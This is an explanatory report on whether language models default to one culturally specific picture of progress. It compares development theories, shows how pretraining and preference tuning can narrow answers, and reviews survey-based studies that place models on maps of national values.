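# Do Language Models Default to One Culturally Specific Picture of Progress?

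## Pictures of progress, and what it means for a model to have a default

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to whatever a person types. Students, officials and aid workers ask these programs how a country should develop, what a policy should aim for and what a good future would look like. Every answer depends on a picture of progress, meaning a set of assumptions about what makes a society better off, which way societies move, by what means, for whom, and on whose authority. Several pictures from different traditions compete, so it matters whether the models all rely on the same one and whether that one belongs to a single part of the world.

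Take one question: "How can Malawi become better off?"

A growth economist would judge progress first by output. Malawi's economy grew by 1.9% in 2025 while its population grew by 2.6%, so output per person fell for the fourth year running, according to the World Bank's *Malawi Economic Monitor* (2026). The Bank's economists advise the government to unify its exchange rates, remove barriers to trade and expand power generation, so that firms can export and hire. Malawi's own planners also want growth. In the country's long-term plan, *Malawi 2063* (2020), the National Planning Commission aims to make Malawi an industrialized upper-middle-income country by 2063 by developing commercial farming, industry and cities.

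Someone who thinks in terms of human capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, would look first at how people live. In Malawi, stunting affects 38% of children under five, and little more than a third of young children are developing as they should, according to *Determinants of Nurturing Care Behaviours in Malawi*, an ethnographic study of four villages. The same person would also point to the rise in modern contraceptive use, a success that economic output figures miss. Use rose from 7% in 1992 to 66% in 2024, according to *Understanding family planning progress in Malawi* (Alhassan, Chifungo and colleagues, 2026). They would recommend food, clinics, schools and control over one's own fertility, with growth as one way of paying for them.

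Post-growth is an umbrella term for positions that put wellbeing and ecological limits ahead of growth in output. Its supporters' doubts about growth concern rich countries, so they would not tell Malawians to stop growing their economy. They would advise them to provide food, housing and public services directly, narrow inequality, and press rich countries to trade more fairly and use a smaller share of the world's resources.

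The last adviser starts from relationships. An adviser guided by ubuntu, a southern African ethic that Malawians call *umunthu* in Chewa, would ask whether people care for one another, share what they have and settle matters together. A follower of buen vivir, an Andean idea of living well, would say that the condition of the lake, the forests and the soil counts too.

All of these advisers would build clinics. They part company over what the clinics are for, and over what should give way when money runs short. Five parts of a picture of progress make such disagreements easier to locate:

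- the goal, or what counts as being better off: income, freedom, happiness, right relations;
- the direction of history, or whether societies travel one road, several or none, and who is ahead;
- the means, such as markets, state planning, redistribution or moral education;
- the unit that benefits, which may be the individual, the nation, the community or nature;
- the authorities relied on, from economists and UN agencies to elders, scripture or a constitution.

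People can agree on one part of a picture of progress, such as its goal, and disagree about another, such as whose authority it rests on. Malawi's planners want much the same income for their country as the World Bank's economists do, but they complain that it has long made policy "based on foreign paradigms" and call for home-grown solutions.

### The main pictures in their own terms

The best-known version of the growth picture is *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), in which the American economic historian Rostow placed every society in one of five stages. In the traditional society, output per head has a ceiling because people do not regularly apply modern science to production. Next come the preconditions for take-off, when banks appear, a central state forms and people begin to believe that economic progress is possible. Rostow thought that outside Western Europe this stage usually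 began with an intrusion by "more advanced societies". During take-off, investment rises from perhaps 5% of national income to 10% or more, and growth becomes the normal condition. Some sixty years after take-off begins, the economy reaches maturity and can produce any goods it chooses, though not all of them. The last stage is high mass-consumption, when cheap cars and household appliances become widespread.

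Rostow's scheme is less crude than its reputation suggests. He allowed that India and China had launched their take-offs in the 1950s "in quite different ways", and he admitted that a single category for all traditional societies conveys very little. He also wrote that people came to want growth for the sake of something else, whether national dignity, profit, the general welfare or a better life for their children. But in his scheme countries all develop in one direction, and some are further along than others. In modernization theory, this becomes the more general claim that societies pass through broadly the same economic and cultural changes as they grow richer.

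Governments in East Asia also sought to industrialise, but by different means. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson described the pattern in a 1982 book on Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, whose officials chose industries to favour, steered credit towards them and sheltered them from imports. South Korea's government later tied its support for firms to their exports. In this state-led developmentalism, the nation is the main beneficiary and the planning ministry is the authority. The model spread beyond East Asia. Hann, writing for the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute, describes research by Tom Lavers on Ethiopia, where the ruling party built a "developmental state" from the early 1990s through the 2010s and presented it as part of a national renaissance. Advice on how to achieve growth can therefore conflict. The World Bank's economists want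 Malawi to stop requiring exporters to surrender foreign exchange, whereas South Korea's planners kept foreign exchange under tight control during the country's decades of fastest growth.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to income as the measure of success because people need different amounts of it to do the same things. Someone who cannot walk, for example, needs more money to get to work. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he described development as the expansion of the real freedoms that people enjoy. He distinguished a functioning, which is something a person does or is, such as being well fed, from a capability, which is the real opportunity to achieve it. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but the one who fasts could eat, and so has a capability that the other lacks. Sen declined to fix a universal list of capabilities and left the choice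 to public discussion.

The United Nations built part of this thinking into the Human Development Index (HDI), first published in 1990. *Knowledge and beliefs about national development and developmental hierarchies* (Thornton, Binstock and colleagues, 2012) describes the 2005 version, which combined adult literacy and school enrolment, life expectancy at birth, and output per person on a scale from 0 to 1. The UN has since revised the education and income measures. The index does not measure political freedom, which Sen thought essential, and the basic version does not measure the environment. A model that cites the HDI is using a broader measure than output alone, but one that still ranks countries on a single scale from low to high.

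Post-growth writers also reject output as the measure of progress, and they question whether rich countries should pursue more of it at all. *What is required for a post-growth model?* (Van Eynde, Dillman and colleagues, 2026) names three goals: environmental sustainability, social equity and human wellbeing. It holds that a gain in one cannot make up for a loss in another. It defines wellbeing as the satisfaction of human needs, which, unlike wants, are universal and can be fully met. Post-growth positions differ considerably. Steady-state economists want to stabilize resource use within environmental limits, while advocates of degrowth want to replace global capitalism with an economy based on justice, sufficiency and conviviality. Economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" sets a floor of essential needs and a ceiling of planetary limits, and the wellbeing economy is a looser programme of fairness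 and participation.

King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan introduced the phrase Gross National Happiness in the 1970s, and the country's 2008 constitution obliges the state to promote the conditions for pursuing it. The official index draws on surveys in nine domains: living standards, health, education, governance, ecology, time use, psychological wellbeing, community vitality, and culture. Material living standards are therefore one part of progress among nine, and the continuity of Bhutanese culture is another. Rostow, by contrast, expected traditional values to adapt to the needs of modern production.

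Ecuador wrote a different ideal into law in the same year. The preamble to the *Constitution of the Republic of Ecuador* (2008), in the Constitute Project's English edition, states a resolve to build a new form of public coexistence "in harmony with nature" and so achieve *sumak kawsay*, Kichwa for the good way of living (*buen vivir* in Spanish). Article 71, reproduced by the British charity FDSD, gives nature, or Pacha Mama, a right to respect for its existence and to the regeneration of its life cycles, and any person or community can call on the authorities to enforce it. The constitution therefore protects nature for its own sake, whereas a post-growth modeller might protect it because human wellbeing depends on it.

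It is much less clear what buen vivir requires of a finance minister. According to the policy site SDG16+, the constitution uses the term 25 times without defining it. Article 3.5 gives the state the familiar duties of planning national development, eliminating poverty, promoting sustainable development and redistributing wealth. The constitution even has a "Regime of Development" alongside its "Regime of Buen Vivir". The drafters kept conventional development but made it serve another goal.

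Ubuntu has a maxim, "a person is a person through other persons", and philosophers disagree about what follows from it. Metz (2017), in *Replacing Development*, places value in relationships of a kind he calls communion. Communion combines identifying with others, which means sharing a way of life and a sense of belonging, with solidarity, which means acting for their good out of sympathy. Molefe, in *Ubuntu and Development*, places value in personal moral growth instead. He holds that a good life consists in having a generous and compassionate character, which people can acquire only through relationships, and that a just society is arranged so that everyone can try to acquire one. Metz would drop the word "development", while Molefe keeps it and gives it a moral meaning.

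Metz criticizes development as anthropocentric, individualist and technocratic because it gives moral weight only to human beings, counts benefits person by person, and leaves decisions to experts. He rejects most of the usual complaints, including that it is too materialistic, too scientific or insufficiently spiritual. His own ethic gives higher animals a partial moral status because people can care for them and feel a bond with them. That stops well short of rights for rivers and ecosystems, so it is a mistake to treat ubuntu and buen vivir as one "indigenous" view.

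Sorted by the five parts, and at the cost of flattening some internal disputes, the pictures compare as follows.

| Picture | Goal | Direction of history | Means | Who benefits | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rostow's stages | Self-sustaining growth, then mass consumption | One road, with Britain first | Investment, technology, a modernizing elite | Nation and consumer | Economic history |
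| State-led developmentalism | Industrial strength | Catching up with the leaders | Planned industries, directed credit | Nation | Planning ministry |
| Capabilities | Real freedoms | No fixed sequence | Schools, health care, public debate | Individual | Public reasoning; for the HDI, UN statistics |
| Post-growth | Needs met within ecological limits | Rich countries should leave the growth path | Resource caps, redistribution, public services | People and ecosystems | Earth science, ecological economics |
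| Gross National Happiness | Balanced wellbeing | A national path | Policy guided by nine domains | People and their culture | Monarchy, constitution, national surveys |
| Buen vivir | Living well in harmony with nature | No single ladder | Rights, planning, redistribution | Community and nature | Indigenous thought, constitution |
| Ubuntu | Communion or virtuous character | Moral growth, which can also reverse | Relationships, consensus | Persons in community | Shared custom and its interpreters |

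### Why "Western" is an imprecise label

Critics often call the growth picture Western. Much of it did arise in the West, and Western countries have long served as its examples, though neither fact shows who holds the picture now. Hann recalls that President Truman, in his 1949 inaugural address, cast the United States as the country that would help poorer ones catch up. Metz defines development as the attempt to improve non-Western people's standard of living and protect their rights "as exemplified by the West".

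The sociologist Arland Thornton uses the term developmental idealism for the belief that modern society is good and attainable, together with a set of ideas about how to get there. In *Developmental Idealism*, Thornton, Dorius and Swindle (2015) list economic growth, education, small families, gender equality and democratic government among its ideals. They trace it to the elites of northwest Europe and argue that ordinary people and elites throughout the world have since adopted it, many without recognizing it as a belief.

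There is fairly strong survey evidence that people in many countries rate countries' development much as the UN does. Between 2004 and 2009, Thornton, Binstock and their team ran 15 surveys in 13 countries, including Iran, Nepal, Egypt and China, and asked people to rate countries on development without defining the word. Average ratings tracked the UN's Human Development Index closely everywhere, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. For 908 men in a rural district of Malawi, the correlation was 0.85. Individual opinions varied more than the averages suggest, and half of those men had individual correlations below about 0.6, but their ratings still resembled the UN's. Japan's average rating often came close to that of the United States, so respondents were not simply placing the West on top.

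People can recognize the ranking without wanting to move up it, and Thornton and colleagues did not ask whether their respondents thought it good or just. *Developmental Idealism and Cultural Models of the Family in Malawi* goes a little further, using surveys of rural and urban Malawian men from 2009 and 2010. Many of the men linked modern societies with modern kinds of family, and better-educated men did so more. Schools therefore probably help spread these beliefs, though the beliefs also encountered older local values. Whether people in poor countries want growth, and whether growth is good for them, are separate disputes that belong with the evidence on development advice.

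The label "Western" also fails to separate the growth picture from its critics. Post-growth, the sharpest critique of that picture, has its academic base largely in rich countries; Van Eynde and colleagues work in Barcelona, Reykjavík and Leeds. A model that plays down growth may therefore have swapped one Western picture for another. Sen, by contrast, is Indian, and Mahbub ul Haq, who led the creation of the HDI, was Pakistani, though both had studied at Cambridge.

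Politicians also use the label. Bakili Muluzi, Malawi's president from 1994 to 2004, handed out cash and maize at party rallies and defended the practice as *umunthu*. When critics questioned whether the handouts showed that spirit, he told them not to copy Western ideas. Tambulasi and Kayuni (2005) argue in *Can African Feet Divorce Western Shoes?* that the handouts were secretive and favoured his own supporters, and that *umunthu* and democratic accountability are compatible. Malawi's planners later listed an aversion to handouts among the national values. Malawians disagree about how a government should act under their own tradition, so an answer that presented either ubuntu or Rostow's theory as "the Malawian view" would misdescribe them.

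It is more precise to ask separately where an idea arose, who holds it today, and which countries serve as its examples to follow.

### What a default is

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and training adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. It can then continue a World Bank report or a sermon, depending on which it receives. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers, on judgements by people or other AI systems about which of two answers is better, and on written principles. The model then behaves as an assistant with a recognizable manner of answering.

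A model's default is the answer it tends to give when the prompt, the text a user types in, names no culture, country, role or viewpoint. The term describes the model's output and implies nothing about whether the model has beliefs. One reply is weak evidence of a default, because a model's word choice is partly random and small changes to the prompt's wording can alter the answer. Researchers therefore have to ask many times and in several ways. The default can also depend on the product, since companies often add instructions that the user never sees.

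By this definition the question about Malawi is a borderline case, because it names a country as its subject but gives no standpoint from which to answer. "How can a poor country become better off?" specifies neither a country nor a standpoint. Researchers call an instruction like "Answer as a Malawian farmer would" country prompting. It tests whether a model can leave its default rather than what that default is.

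### What a "yes" would require

The claim that language models default to one culturally specific picture of progress combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Models have a stable default. The same assumptions must come back when someone repeats the question, rewords it, or asks for an essay in place of a multiple-choice answer. If growth wins under one wording and loses under the next, there is no settled picture to describe.

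2. The default is narrow. A reply that mentions income, schools, forests and community looks broad, and almost any long reply will mention them all. The harder test is which of them prevails when they conflict, whose research the model cites, and which serious positions never appear.

3. The default belongs to a particular culture. It must lie closer to the views of some populations than of others, which calls for a human yardstick such as the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart of national values drawn from surveys. Developmental idealism is the main rival explanation. A default in favour of schooling, small families and rising incomes could be perfectly narrow and still match what many people in Nepal or Malawi think.

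4. The default shapes the advice that users get. A model might rank the environment above growth in a questionnaire and then hand a finance ministry a conventional export plan. Only tests that ask for advice, and look at what the model recommends, can show whether the assumptions reach the people who rely on it.

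## How training can turn a mixed body of text into one usual answer

A language model can train on World Bank reports, sermons, degrowth manifestos and Ecuador's constitution, all of which are on the web. Yet someone who asks it twenty times how a poor country can become better off may get much the same answer each time. Four steps lead from the text to that answer: developers collect the text, the model learns which words tend to follow which, post-training makes some answers more likely than others, and the software picks one.

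### The text developers collect

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. English makes up 44.8% of its October 2025 collection, according to Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* Russian, German, Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish each make up between 4% and just over 6%. Hindi, with about 609 million speakers, makes up 0.19%, and Hausa, with 94 million, makes up 0.003%. Per speaker, English has roughly 90 times as much text as Hindi.

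Developers then filter and reweight the text they collect, so the web's proportions are only a starting point. *MrBERT* (2026) gives a full breakdown of the training data for a multilingual model that analyses text but does not chat. English made up 67% of the data, or 4.12 trillion of 6.11 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Spanish came next with 9%, and every other human language listed is European.

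Breakdowns of training text by language have become scarce for chat models. OpenAI reported in 2020 that about 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 did not describe how the company had built the dataset. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave multilingual text as about 8% of the total but did not split that figure by language.

A text's language is only a rough guide to its picture of progress. English text includes Nigerian newspapers, Sen's books and a good deal of degrowth research. In Thornton's surveys, people from Nepal to Malawi rated countries much as the UN does, so adding Nepali or Chewa text would not necessarily add a different picture. It would be more useful to know what share of writing about development treats progress as growth, as capability or as right relations, but that can't be calculated from language shares.

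### What the model learns from frequencies

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of passages on how a poor country can become better off frame the question in terms of growth, 20% in terms of health, schooling and freedom, and 10% in terms of community and nature.

Pretraining penalizes the model when it gives a low probability to the word that comes next. If pᵢ is the share of framing i in the text and qᵢ is the probability that the model gives it, the average penalty is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. If 70% of the text used the growth framing and 10% used the community framing, an ideally trained model would use them at the same rates, so its answers would be no more lopsided than the text.

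Each framing's share also depends on the preceding text. After the opening lines of a sermon, the rarest of the three framings may become the most likely. A question on its own provides few such cues, so the model produces whatever usually follows similar questions.

### How post-training sharpens the mix

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers. In principle, the model should again produce different answers in the same proportions as the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found no inherent tendency towards uniformity at this stage. Outputs could be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

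Preference tuning works differently. Raters, human or AI, compare pairs of answers, and developers turn their choices into a score, or reward, r(y) for each answer y. They then adjust the model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model:

average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) is the tuned model's. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the price of drifting. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the result derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026):

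π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Tuning multiplies each of the model's old probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If raters score the three framings equally, the factors are equal and the probabilities stay at 70, 20 and 10 percent.

Raters probably do not score them equally, because people tend to like what sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more predictable answer, as measured by a pretrained model, also earned a higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to. They modelled the reward as true quality plus α log π₀(y), where α is the strength of the bias, and estimated α at 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another. Putting that reward into the formula gives:

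π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the exponent γ greater than 1. When the framings have the same true quality, each one's share in the tuned model is its original share raised to the power γ, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. With γ = 3, which means that α is twice β, the cubes of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are 0.343, 0.008 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum, 0.352, gives the last row below.

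| Exponent γ | Growth | Health, schooling, freedom | Community and nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no typicality bias) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 90.7% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

A framing that filled a tenth of the text now turns up in about one answer in 350.

The exponent of 3 is only an example. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues measured α from the average probability per token and on one dataset's rating scale. Their estimates therefore can't be used to work out a commercial model's exponent.

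A less common framing can still become the usual answer if raters score its true quality high enough. At γ = 3, the 20% framing becomes as likely as the 70% one if raters score its true quality about 3.8β higher. Without typicality bias, a lead of 1.25β would be enough. If raters followed a written principle of favouring sustainability, a minority view in the text could therefore become the default.

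Tuning can amplify a majority preference among raters in the same way. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two framings before tuning, and raters prefer the first in 70% of comparisons. The usual scoring method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts that preference into a reward gap of about 0.85. The tuned model then gives the first framing 70% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if β is 0.1.

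*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the training objective rather than to raters' taste. Maximizing average reward pushes all the probability onto whichever answer scores best, and the drift penalty only restrains that push. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly reports that, without the penalty, outputs kept getting less varied as training went on. The explanations based on the objective and on raters' taste could both be true, but they call for different fixes. Correcting for raters' typicality bias would restore the split of 70, 20 and 10 percent. The 2026 paper's remedy divides each answer's reward by its probability, so three equally good framings would end up with a third each.

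Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly tested whether training enlarges majorities. They chose American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then built eleven sets of training examples, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and used them to train three small models in five ways.

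On reworded versions of the training questions, every training method made models lean further towards the more common group than the examples did. Supervised fine-tuning alone had this effect, whereas simple copying would have matched the examples. On new questions the models leaned the same way, but less. When they reasoned before answering, their leanings stayed close to the proportions in the examples. The questions were multiple-choice and about American opinion, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how strongly it would affect an essay about Malawi.

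### Picking one answer

The trained model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software then selects one. Before selecting, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results so they sum to one. If each framing were a single token, a temperature of one third would cube the shares again, and a temperature of zero would produce the growth framing every time.

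Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that answers stayed similar even at high temperatures, and traced part of the loss of variety to the hidden markers that separate a user's words from the model's. Zhang and colleagues scored the variety of one model's poems at successive stages of training. The score fell from 45.4% for the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning.

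Much of the lost variety can still be recovered. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and it kept the poems' score at around 30%. Models kept answering California and Texas when asked simply to name a US state. But when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for a list with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a large body of pretraining text.

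Asking a model for probabilities may not be what makes its answers more varied. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers to simple questions when asked to list up to 100, and 87.2% when the prompt also used the verbalized-sampling wording, which asks for probabilities. Whether or not the probabilities help, a model that always describes progress as growth may be able to produce the alternatives.

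### Which countries models name when the question names none

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues looked for a default by asking eight models 1,320 questions about culture in 24 languages. One example was what the dominant religion is in a "region/place" left for the model to choose. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-4o mini then listed the countries mentioned in every answer, including its own answers.

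The models picked a country where the language of the question is official about two-thirds of the time. Excluding those cases, Japan averaged 577 mentions per language, the United States 414, India 197, China 170 and France 153. Japan came first in five of the eight models and the United States in two, with one tie.

The ranking changes with the subject. The United States leads on economy, politics and history, so Japan's overall lead comes from the other eight subjects, which include food, the arts and daily life. The economic questions are the most relevant to progress. Their wording may not be neutral, because the researchers' plan describes the topic of growth and development as "Paths to modernization and sustainability".

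Pretraining text seems to affect how many different countries the models name. They named more in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.84. To find out when the concentration on a few countries begins, the researchers compared eight pretrained ("base") models with their tuned versions, in English only. They also tested OLMo, a family of open models whose developers release the intermediate stages. Evenness in the table runs from 0, when all mentions go to one country, to 1, when they are spread equally.

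| Model and stage | Japan | United States | No usable answer | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models, base | 148 | 299 | 243 | 0.73 |
| Average of eight models, tuned | 341 | 343 | 13 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 64 | 97 | 109 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 130 | 520 | 252 | 0.63 |
| OLMo 2 7B, final | 163 | 566 | 53 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 35 | 186 | 608 | 0.74 |
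| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 395 | 212 | 85 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 478 | 171 | 41 | 0.64 |

OLMo's answers become much more concentrated during supervised fine-tuning, and later tuning changes them much less. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training, especially fine-tuning, contributes most to this concentration.

Their numbers support a narrower version of their conclusion that tuning pulls models towards both the United States and Japan. Base models left far more questions unanswered, and when only answered questions are counted, mentions of the United States barely changed across the eight models, from 0.28 to 0.26 per question, while mentions of Japan nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.26. Not every model converged on those two countries. The three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, named China almost five times as often after tuning.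 Fine-tuning moved OLMo 2 7B towards the United States and OLMo 3 7B towards Japan, which suggests that the country a model favours depends on the particular example answers as well as on the wider web.

One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers showed the base models sample answers that named countries, because base models do not reliably answer questions. When the researchers gave three tuned OLMo models the same prompt, the leanings largely remained, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

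Studies of other biases differ on when bias grows during training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured a total bias of 35.8% in OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after a final round of reinforcement learning. The component that the paper calls deep stayed close to its pretrained level throughout. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a small OLMo 2 model's score on a test of social stereotypes barely changed after fine-tuning, going from 0.591 to 0.599 and then to 0.594.

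These country counts measure which places a model mentions, not which values it expresses. A model can name the United States as a warning in an answer about inequality, for example. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) came a little closer to measuring ideas of progress by asking people and models to pick a successful country and write about it. The models chose Asian countries between 57% and 100% of the time, compared with 47% for the human participants. Eight percent of the people chose an African country, and only one of the models did. The models' choices were narrow without being Western, but an Asian country can still illustrate the picture of progress as growth, as South Korea often does.

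### Telling the sources apart

A default in favour of growth could come from the training text, from the raters and the written principles that guide them, or from the model's tendency to give one tidy answer. These sources overlap because typicality bias leads raters to reward answers that are familiar from the text. Experiments can still separate their effects by changing one source and holding the others fixed.

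Researchers could test the effect of the training text by training several models on different mixtures and tuning them all identically. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) shows that training on different mixtures is feasible. In one set of runs, English rose from 20% to 60% of the training text while the amounts in other languages stayed almost constant. Asking such models about progress would show whether English text favors a particular picture of it. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, reported that GPT models gave English-culture answers to questions in other languages and attributed this to the predominance of English data. The same experiment could check that explanation. Varying how texts in a single language frame progress would be an even better test.

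To test how much the raters and principles matter, researchers would start from one pretrained model and vary who judges its answers, or by what rules. Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using survey groups in place of raters. In *Value Drifts* (2025), a base model answered neutrally on whether to stop immigration, but after post-training it gave answers favouring immigration. The paper also reports that preference tuning changed a model's values little when the two answers in each pair expressed similar values. If raters seldom compare a growth plan with a post-growth plan, the example answers used earlier in training probably matter more than the raters do.

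Outsiders can rarely run this test on commercial models. Chalkidis (2025) read the public documents behind GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen for *Decoding Alignment*. All the developers aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but none of these aims defines progress. Chalkidis found little in the documents about how the companies chose their raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect their judgements. Several companies now publish the principles they train on, but readers can't tell from the principles alone how raters applied them.

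The tidy-answer habit is the easiest of the three to test, because the test needs only a finished model. Researchers would ask one model for a single answer many times, and then for ten different answers with probabilities. If post-growth and ubuntu appear in the lists with sizeable probabilities but never in the single answers, the model is leaving out views it can readily produce because of the habit. If all ten answers are variations on an export plan, the cause comes earlier, in the text or in the raters' judgements.

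## Placing models on survey maps of national values

Training can narrow a model's answers without making them Western. To see whose views a model's usual answers resemble, researchers compare them with the answers people in many countries gave to the same survey questions. The World Values Survey (WVS), an academic project, has asked about religion, family, politics and the economy since 1981, and its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, runs the Global Attitudes surveys. Both use mostly multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer in the same form as a person.

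### From survey question to similarity score

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gathered 2,556 of these questions, 2,203 from Pew and 353 from the WVS, into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. They then took four steps, which other studies follow with variations.

1. They gave the model each question with its answer options and named no country.
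2. They turned the model's response into a distribution, meaning a probability for each option.
3. They worked out what share of respondents in each country had chosen each option.
4. They scored how alike the two distributions were and averaged the scores over all the questions.

For the second step, Durmus and colleagues recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. Other researchers ask the same question many times and count the replies, or ask the model to state percentages. These methods can give different results. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes a comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which stated percentages came closest to the human figures. Models could often describe a group's spread of opinion but failed to reproduce it when they answered as individual members.

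The similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the model's distribution, Q is the country's and M is the average of the two, then:

score = 1 − √[½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)]

KL is the measure of difference used in the tuning formula, here calculated as Σ p log₂(p/m). Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no option in common score 0.

Suppose a question asks whether the environment or economic growth should come first. A model splits 90/10 for the environment and a country's people split 50/50, so M, the average of the two, is 70/30. The model's KL term is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.168, and the country's is 0.126. The two terms average 0.147, the square root of that is 0.383, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score of about 0.62. A country that split 10/90 would score 0.27.

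This score ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "strongly agree", a model that always answers "agree" scores 0, and so does one that always answers "strongly disagree". Many researchers therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move along the scale, and how far. On a four-point scale, the distance would be one third of the maximum for the model that answers "agree" and the full maximum for the one that answers "strongly disagree".

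### How the Inglehart–Welzel map works

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized a country's values as a position on a chart with two axes. They calculated the position from ten survey indicators, each of which relates mainly to one axis.

| Axis | Indicator | Answer that moves a country towards the second pole |
|---|---|---|
| Survival to self-expression | Happiness | Very happy |
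| | Trust | Most people can be trusted |
| | Petitions | Has signed one, or might |
| | Homosexuality | Justifiable |
| | National aims | More say in government and free speech, ahead of order and fighting rising prices |
| Traditional to secular-rational | God | Not important in one's life |
| | Qualities for children | Independence, ahead of obedience and religious faith |
| | Abortion | Justifiable |
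| | National pride | Not very proud |
| | Authority | More respect for authority would be bad |

Tao, Viberg and colleagues rebuilt the map so that they could add models to it (*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, 2023). They started with 393,536 sets of answers from the WVS and its European counterpart, collected between 2005 and 2022. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of answers on which respondents differ most, and a second sum uncorrelated with the first. They then rotated the two sums to line up with recognizable groups of questions, rescaled each person's two scores and averaged them by country. They left out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there.

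The two axes account for 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so the map leaves out most of the differences in their answers.

To place a model, the researchers ask it the ten questions, apply the same weights to its answers and plot the resulting point. They measure cultural distance as the straight-line distance from that point to a country's point.

### What the first studies found

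Durmus and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested one of its models. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and most of the people who rated its answers were North Americans. A few of its written principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers still leaned toward those of the same countries. The researchers were surprised that the amount of preference tuning did not strongly affect whose opinions the model resembled.

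In the same year, *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, compared one of OpenAI's GPT models with 94,278 people in 65 nations. They drew 1,000 replies from the model to each question and kept 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. Across 49 nations, resemblance to GPT fell as cultural distance from the United States grew (correlation −0.70). It rose with the UN's Human Development Index (correlation 0.85).

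Atari and colleagues concluded that GPT has a WEIRD psychology, meaning it resembles people in Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. But GPT also differed from every human population on two of the minor patterns in the data, so the country closest to a model can still be quite different from it.

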